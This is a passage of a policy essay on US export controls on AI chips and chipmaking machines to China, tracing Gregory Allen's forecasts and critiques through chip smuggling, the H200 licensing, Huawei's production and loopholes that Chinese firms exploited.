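Smugglers also took chips into China, but the amount is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Court cases provide firmer but smaller figures. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that they had exported or tried to export.

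The Megaspeed case is closer to Allen's scenario. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Justice Department is investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China, which has not been proven. ABC News' timeline of the government's response is also relevant to another of Allen's worries, the capacity of BIS. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police the next month. In November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company.

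Allen had blamed the problem mainly on a lack of money, staff and intelligence support. Congress did keep BIS short of money, giving it $191 million in both fiscal 2023 and 2024. But Trump suggested a different reason for the Megaspeed delay, which more staff would not have solved: the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. BIS (2026) even announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its remote-access rule.

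### Older chips and open-source tools

Allen also expected China to look for leverage in older chips, made at 28 nanometres and above, which go into washing machines, cars and aircraft. China's share of world chipmaking capacity had risen from 9 per cent in 2011 to 16 per cent in 2021, before the controls. The controls may have strengthened this trend, because they left Chinese firms able to buy machines legally only for older production. The US government responded by doubling its tariff on Chinese chips to 50 per cent in January 2025.

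In October 2025 China blocked exports from the Chinese plant of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took control of the company. Carmakers on several continents ran short of cheap, simple chips. Allen had feared this kind of leverage, but its source was unexpected. Nexperia made many of the chips in Europe and sent them to China only for packaging, so China's leverage depended little on its share of chip factories.

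His concern about open-source tools is harder to test. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was funding freely available chip design technology that he thought might compete with American products and help China get around the controls. He admitted that the public descriptions of the projects were not detailed enough to tell whether it would. There was demand for such tools in China, where Shenzhen's local government was already subsidising organisations that bought open-source or Chinese alternatives to American design software. In 2023 members of Congress raised a similar objection to RISC-V, a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor follows.

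### The H20 and the H200

When Allen forecast a widening gap, he assumed that the performance limits would stay fixed, but the United States changed them. After it tightened the limits in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the new ones. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later.

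In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much stronger H200. Its processing score is about 15,800, more than three times the original limit of 4,800. BIS implemented the change in January 2026 by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and meet a limit on memory speed. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the seller must show that Chinese orders will not delay American ones, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the importer must screen its customers, including remote users of the chips, for military ties and names on American lists.

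This policy depends on telling civilian buyers from military ones inside China, which Allen argued in 2022 was not realistic. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Actual sales were far smaller, largely because of Beijing. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" so far. American reluctance does not seem to have been the obstacle, as The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In August, China began to admit H200s for ByteDance and Tencent,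 licensing imports case by case. Each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in its third quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, that would be about 96,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the three million in the Council's scenario. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them, despite having American approval. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, who thinks Beijing prefers to build demand for its own chip industry. Part of China's shortage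 of Nvidia chips in 2026 is therefore Beijing's choice.

### The computing gap in 2026

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures of rooftop cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its buildings could use, based on the number and size of the units. They then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which processors were probably inside. They estimated that about 113,000 Ascend chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is one of the largest in China, but it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

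Production is even more lopsided. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's new Ascend 950 is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Nvidia would produce roughly 25 times as much computing power. These comparisons use advertised peak speeds and are rough. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's older 910C at 0.76 of an H100, while Somala and Bye rate the newer 950 at only half of one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China as a whole at about nine to one. One would expect a smaller ratio there, since Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips.

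Allen was partly right that the gap would widen. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Even if the delay stays constant, the difference in computing power grows when both companies multiply their performance over time. But Huawei was far behind before the controls, and it might have been just as far behind without them. The controls more clearly kept Chinese companies from freely making up the difference by buying from Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory beside an AI processor, also limits Huawei's output, but the United States did not restrict sales of that memory to China until December 2024.

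Chinese substitutes have nevertheless become usable. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek still served users mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed training of its next model. By December 2026 DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, users typically waited about a quarter of a second for an answer to begin, although the system had already stored most of the text it needed to process.

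DeepSeek also published the software, which other companies can now use to run models on Huawei chips. This is a step towards the alternative to Nvidia's CUDA that critics predicted in 2022. The software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and it runs finished models, which requires less coordination between chips than training them.

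## What did Allen later tell ChinaTalk had gone wrong?

By the end of 2024 Allen still supported the controls, but he had become a sharp critic of how the government ran them. He explained why on ChinaTalk on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued a large new set of rules. Schneider's other guest was Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) contains the first part of the transcript. Schneider said he would give the rules a C+ at most. Allen was milder. He called them "a mixed picture" and said they were stronger than the October 2023 revision but late, with major gaps.

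The rules banned sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to all of China, two years after the ban on AI chips. Patel said this memory accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip. The rules also extended the foreign direct product rule to any chipmaking machine that contains even one chip made with American equipment. Allen said almost every such machine in the world does, including Chinese ones. Japan and the Netherlands got an exemption for machines shipped from their own territory. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries.

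### What officials misjudged about Nvidia

The October 2022 chip limits failed for a year because Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 in China. Allen reported how this happened in a March 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Government sources told him that officials had expected the limits to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a much weaker Nvidia chip from 2017. The officials thought Nvidia would need several years to design a new chip that stayed under just one of the two limits.

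But Nvidia builds tiny electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off parts with manufacturing defects. It turned A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their links to other chips. The H800, a slowed version of the H100, needed only minor redesign. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the limits until October 2023. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China over roughly that period, although some of those sales were of chips that had little to do with AI.

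DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s. Allen therefore blamed its success "in large part" on the flaws of the first controls. He thought the claim was plausible because many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make the most of slow links between chips, the H800's weakness.

### Why stages invite stockpiling

Allen's main complaint on ChinaTalk was that the US government updated the controls too slowly. He said it managed one update a year, while Chinese buyers and their suppliers searched for loopholes all the time. If buyers can guess what the next update will restrict, they have months to stock up on it.

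His clearest example was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, also from December 2024, Allen wrote that press reports in late July named HBM as likely the next product to be restricted. Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August, and the ban came in December. CXMT had reportedly started buying machines in February to make its own HBM, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting those machines.

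Stockpiled machines also give engineers something to copy. Patel said YMTC expected a ban on the machines that etch deep, narrow holes in memory chips, so it bought many from the American firm Lam Research, with years of spare parts. It then ran Chinese machines beside them and compared the data. In the second part of the transcript, on ChinaTalk, Patel compared the policy to taking a few pieces from a child's jigsaw puzzle when the child can still finish it. Allen added that Washington was removing the pieces "one at a time, giving China time to stockpile."

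He made the same point at a House hearing in April 2025, saying that officials argue over whether to launch a surprise attack or no attack, and then "compromise on attack without the surprise". Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) also quotes him as saying that Huawei had used the delay to build a "multi-year stockpile" of memory. His own report a month earlier, based on industry sources, gave a lower and safer estimate, that Huawei had enough for at least a year of production.

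Some of the delay had a purpose. Patel pointed out that an overnight ban would leave memory makers with stock they could not sell elsewhere, because Nvidia and other big customers no longer wanted the older type that China was buying. Officials also had to consult several departments, American companies and allied governments. They had skipped most of this consultation for the October 2022 controls, and the former BIS official Kevin Wolf noted on ChinaTalk at the time that companies had no chance to think through the unintended consequences. He called stockpiling "a constant dilemma with export controls."

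### Rules that depend on what a factory makes

The restrictions on most chipmaking machines had a different weakness, because they depended on what the buyer's factory made. Many of these machines can help make either ordinary 28-nanometre chips or advanced 7-nanometre ones, and the seller often had little evidence beyond the customer's word of which kind the factory made.

Allen thought the new rules amounted to an admission that the existing ban on supplying factories that made advanced chips had not worked well. If supplying them was already illegal, he asked on ChinaTalk, why did BIS need to name the factories? He still thought the controls had had some effect. In the December paper he wrote that SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month, but was stuck in the low tens of thousands.

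His March 2025 report describes how SMIC planned to get past that limit. Industry sources told him that two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had assured American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometres, and had denied any connection with Huawei. SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei factory in Dongguan bought etching, deposition and inspection machines legally. SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to use all their machines. The sources said that between late 2024 and early 2025, machines from all three buyers went to SMIC's 7-nanometre factory in Shanghai, which was short of these types. SMIC expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The account rests on anonymous sources, but the method resembles the resale of Xeon processors after the 2015 ban.

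Companies also found ways around numerical limits. The 2022 limit for DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, was 18 nanometres. According to Patel, CXMT had a 17-nanometre process and relabelled it 18.5. The December rules added physical measurements of the memory cells to prevent this, but BIS still left CXMT off the Entity List. "It's baffling", Allen said, since the United States was banning foreign HBM while sparing China's own champion. His paper offered an explanation: CXMT was expanding so fast that toolmakers didn't want to lose its orders, and an unconfirmed press report said Japan had argued against listing it.

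XMC, another company trying to make HBM, did go on the list, but with an exemption that let it keep buying less advanced equipment. Allen feared that it would buy machines for older chips and later use them to make HBM. He also warned that BIS could settle such questions in advisory opinions, which are letters, mostly unpublished, in which it explains to a company how the rules apply to it. Other departments generally have no say in these opinions. A letter stating that a particular factory does not make advanced chips can allow that factory to get American equipment, regardless of what the 200 pages of published rules seem to require.

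### Proof or suspicion

Allen traced many of these problems to BIS treating Chinese factories as a law-enforcement agency would, presuming them innocent until proven guilty. He wanted it to think more like a counterintelligence service. An American accused of spying for China is presumed innocent in criminal court, he said, but can lose a security clearance at once on suspicion alone, because the secrets may be gone by the time there is proof.

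The way companies build chip factories supports him. Patel explained that a company buys and installs most of the machines before a factory makes its first advanced chip. A government that waits for that chip as proof will therefore act after most of the machines have arrived. Many of Huawei's factories were still unlisted in December 2024, some because they weren't yet operating.

Schneider doubted that the government could even gather proof, because it was a private firm that had found TSMC's chips by taking apart a Huawei product. Allen thought the intelligence agencies could help but weren't trying. He cited declassified CIA papers from the 1970s and 1980s that showed extensive work on export enforcement, and asked why Huawei's new phone had caught Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo by surprise during her 2023 visit to China.

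The comparison with security clearances understates the cost of acting on suspicion. If BIS lists a factory that makes only washing-machine chips, American toolmakers lose an honest customer, perhaps to a Japanese or Chinese rival. With hundreds of factories under suspicion, those mistakes could cost billions of dollars a year. Allen's approach is right if a missed factory does more damage than a wrongly listed one. He believed it does, but did not try to measure the damage.

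### Advice for the Trump administration

With Donald Trump about to return to office, Schneider asked whether the United States should replace controls based on use with nationwide ones. Allen answered that nationwide controls had "proven unambiguously most effective", and that companies and allies would find them easier to understand. He also thought "faster and good enough is almost always better than slower and theoretically perfect." His paper also recommends quick, simple rules and frequent updates.

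Patel was more specific. He suggested moving the limit for logic factories from 14 to 28 nanometres, restricting components such as German lenses, and using "a shotgun approach, not a scalpel" so that Chinese engineers would have to solve many problems at once. Allen did not adopt these ideas. He said Trump might put tariffs on the Chinese chips inside finished goods, but presented this as a guess about what would appeal to Trump.

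A nationwide rule would have blocked the sales to SiEn and Pensun. But the limit on AI chips was already nationwide in 2022, and it failed because officials had set it in the wrong place. A nationwide ban on machines that can make both old and new chips would also end a large legal trade that the narrower rules were written to protect. Wolf had praised the 2022 rules for being narrow, saying they were "really tailored" to advanced chips and "not a broad decoupling agenda."

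Allen compared Washington to a couple who cannot agree on which side of the street to build their house and so build it in the middle. He said one could argue consistently for selling China almost everything or almost nothing, but it made no sense to signal a ban and then leave it full of loopholes. Two years later, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still judged a middle path more likely than deal-making with Beijing or firm enforcement.

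### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Allen returned to ChinaTalk on 16 January 2025, the day after BIS issued another rule. The show notes list three subjects: the effort to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei, some revisions to the DRAM rules, and the past two years of BIS policy under Biden. Allen detailed his view of the TSMC affair in his March report and his congressional testimony.

US restrictions had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei got around them by ordering chips through shell companies that posed as independent designers. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than two million dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, for Huawei's Ascend 910B processor, and that Huawei now had them all. The newer 910C uses two of these dies, so Huawei had enough for a million 910Cs. Allen's industry sources said about three-quarters of the processors survived the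 final step, in which the dies are joined to the memory. That would leave 750,000 working processors, half the number of AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C ran trained models at about 60 per cent of the speed of an H100.

The threat of losing American machines deters a factory only if it knows or fears whom it is supplying. The January rule put more of the burden on the factory. It followed the Huawei diversion, according to Semafor's *Last-ditch Biden effort to curb Chinese tech ambitions targets chip sales* (2025). In *DeepSeek*, his written testimony for the April hearing, Allen described the rule as a switch to a white list. A factory starts from a list of designers it can trust with advanced chips rather than looking for customers to refuse, so a newly invented shell company would be left out.

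This is close to the counterintelligence approach Allen had asked for in December, and he thought it would probably stop Huawei from using TSMC again. He still saw a risk that an approved designer would be tempted to order chips on Huawei's behalf.

### What the controls could still achieve

By March 2025, Allen expected less from the controls. In 2022 he had written of choking off China's access to the future of AI, but he now wrote that controls could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts, and that even very aggressive ones were unlikely to give the United States a lead of more than a year or two. He thought such a lead was worth having because American companies might use it to reach human-level AI first and turn that into a more durable advantage. But he warned that sloppy enforcement had already used up all the margin for error.

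Allen disagreed with the many commentators who thought DeepSeek had shown that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. He replied that every leading AI company was already trying to become more efficient, since efficiency saves money. He also pointed out that Nvidia could not make enough chips for its customers, so chips withheld from China went to buyers elsewhere, mostly in the United States. And DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip bans, rather than money, as his company's problem.

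Allen's case also rests on what would have happened without the controls. At the April hearing, CyberScoop reported, he asked where China's industry might be if American policy had been different. In August he said on a CSIS podcast that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in 2019, a year before Nvidia, but the 2020 restrictions then cut it off from its manufacturer. This is good evidence for the earlier measures against Huawei, but much weaker evidence for the October 2022 controls.

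At the hearing, Allen also repeated his complaint about BIS, whose inflation-adjusted budget had fallen since the controls began while its job had become "massively harder". In a January 2026 episode of the same podcast, *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*, he discussed the Trump administration's new policy on H200 sales and Beijing's decision to block imports.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

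Allen gave his fullest answer to the Senate in December 2025. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without facing any American export controls. Tesla's Shanghai factory helped train the suppliers that now serve its Chinese electric-car competitors. Allen concluded from these cases that selling freely to China does not reliably keep it dependent, and that how complex a technology is matters more than whether the United States restricts it.

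Allen conceded that American restrictions had made China want self-reliance more. The turning point was April 2018, when the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The following year YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. But Allen argued that this desire to replace American machines didn't mean China could do it, and the controls also took away parts and expert help that Chinese toolmakers needed.

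Allen noted that YMTC faced no significant controls of its own in 2019 and acted out of fear of future ones. This shows that the October 2022 controls did not start the drive. It also supports his critics, because the fear came from what the United States had done to other Chinese companies.

He then asked the senators to imagine the United States offering to sell China nuclear submarines. China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own, so the sales would not preserve an American lead. The comparison works for a product that only governments buy. But private companies buy most AI chips, and Allen's 2022 account of CUDA implied that they would stay with Nvidia as long as they could. The comparison fits chipmaking machines better, because Beijing was paying for Chinese versions long before the controls.

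On ChinaTalk, Schneider suggested that the half-measures were the worst option for American interests. Full access would have left Chinese companies with little reason to develop their own machines, and a sweeping ban might have made the task look hopeless. Restrictions with many holes gave them a motive and foreign equipment to learn from. Allen partly disagreed, citing solar cells and electric cars, but he accepted that leaky controls were helping China build up its own industry.

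### The case against

Opponents of wider controls warn that foreign companies could take over the business American ones give up. Allen took this risk seriously, and said on ChinaTalk that the controls therefore had to be multilateral. Schneider thought the United States could simply threaten Dutch and Japanese firms with enormous fines, because they could not build their machines without American technology. Allen told the House that using the foreign direct product rule in this way would be "incredibly imposing upon our allies" and might lead them to develop substitutes for American parts. If they did, the United States would lose its leverage as well as the sales.

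The controls also impose costs on the companies that give the United States its advantage. An Asia Society analysis predicted that the controls would cripple American toolmakers, and cited an April 2024 New York Fed study that found significant costs for firms producing the protected technology. Patel told ChinaTalk that the toolmakers' share prices and Chinese revenue had risen sharply since 2022. But those gains came partly from the loopholes, and a ban without them would be much harder on the companies. Castro (2026) argues in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions would weaken American chip companies further and help their Chinese competitors. He prefers targeted enforcement, although Allen's account of SiEn and Pensun shows how hard it is to find the right target.

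Others object that Washington has never settled on what the controls are for. CSIS's *Export Controls*, a 2026 commentary, says that governments have also used them to raise revenue, pursue industrial policy and bargain over trade, and that they have led China to speed up its push for self-sufficiency. Allen had already made a milder criticism about the controls' unclear purpose on ChinaTalk. An executive at the Japanese electronics firm Murata had talked of building separate supply chains for American and Chinese blocs, which Allen thought missed the point. He said the aim was to hold back China's AI industry, and that the Biden administration had done a poor job of explaining this to foreign companies.

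Several of these disputes are about facts, even if nobody has measured them well: how quickly allied companies could replace American parts, how much toolmakers' research depends on Chinese revenue, and how much faster China has moved because of the controls. More evidence would not settle how much commercial loss a given delay is worth, or whether the United States should also try to hold back China's civilian economy.

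In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that the government should combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation. Allen had already accepted in 2025 that the controls could achieve no more than delay. He valued that delay more highly than Wessner does because he expected the next few years of AI development to matter more than the decades after them.
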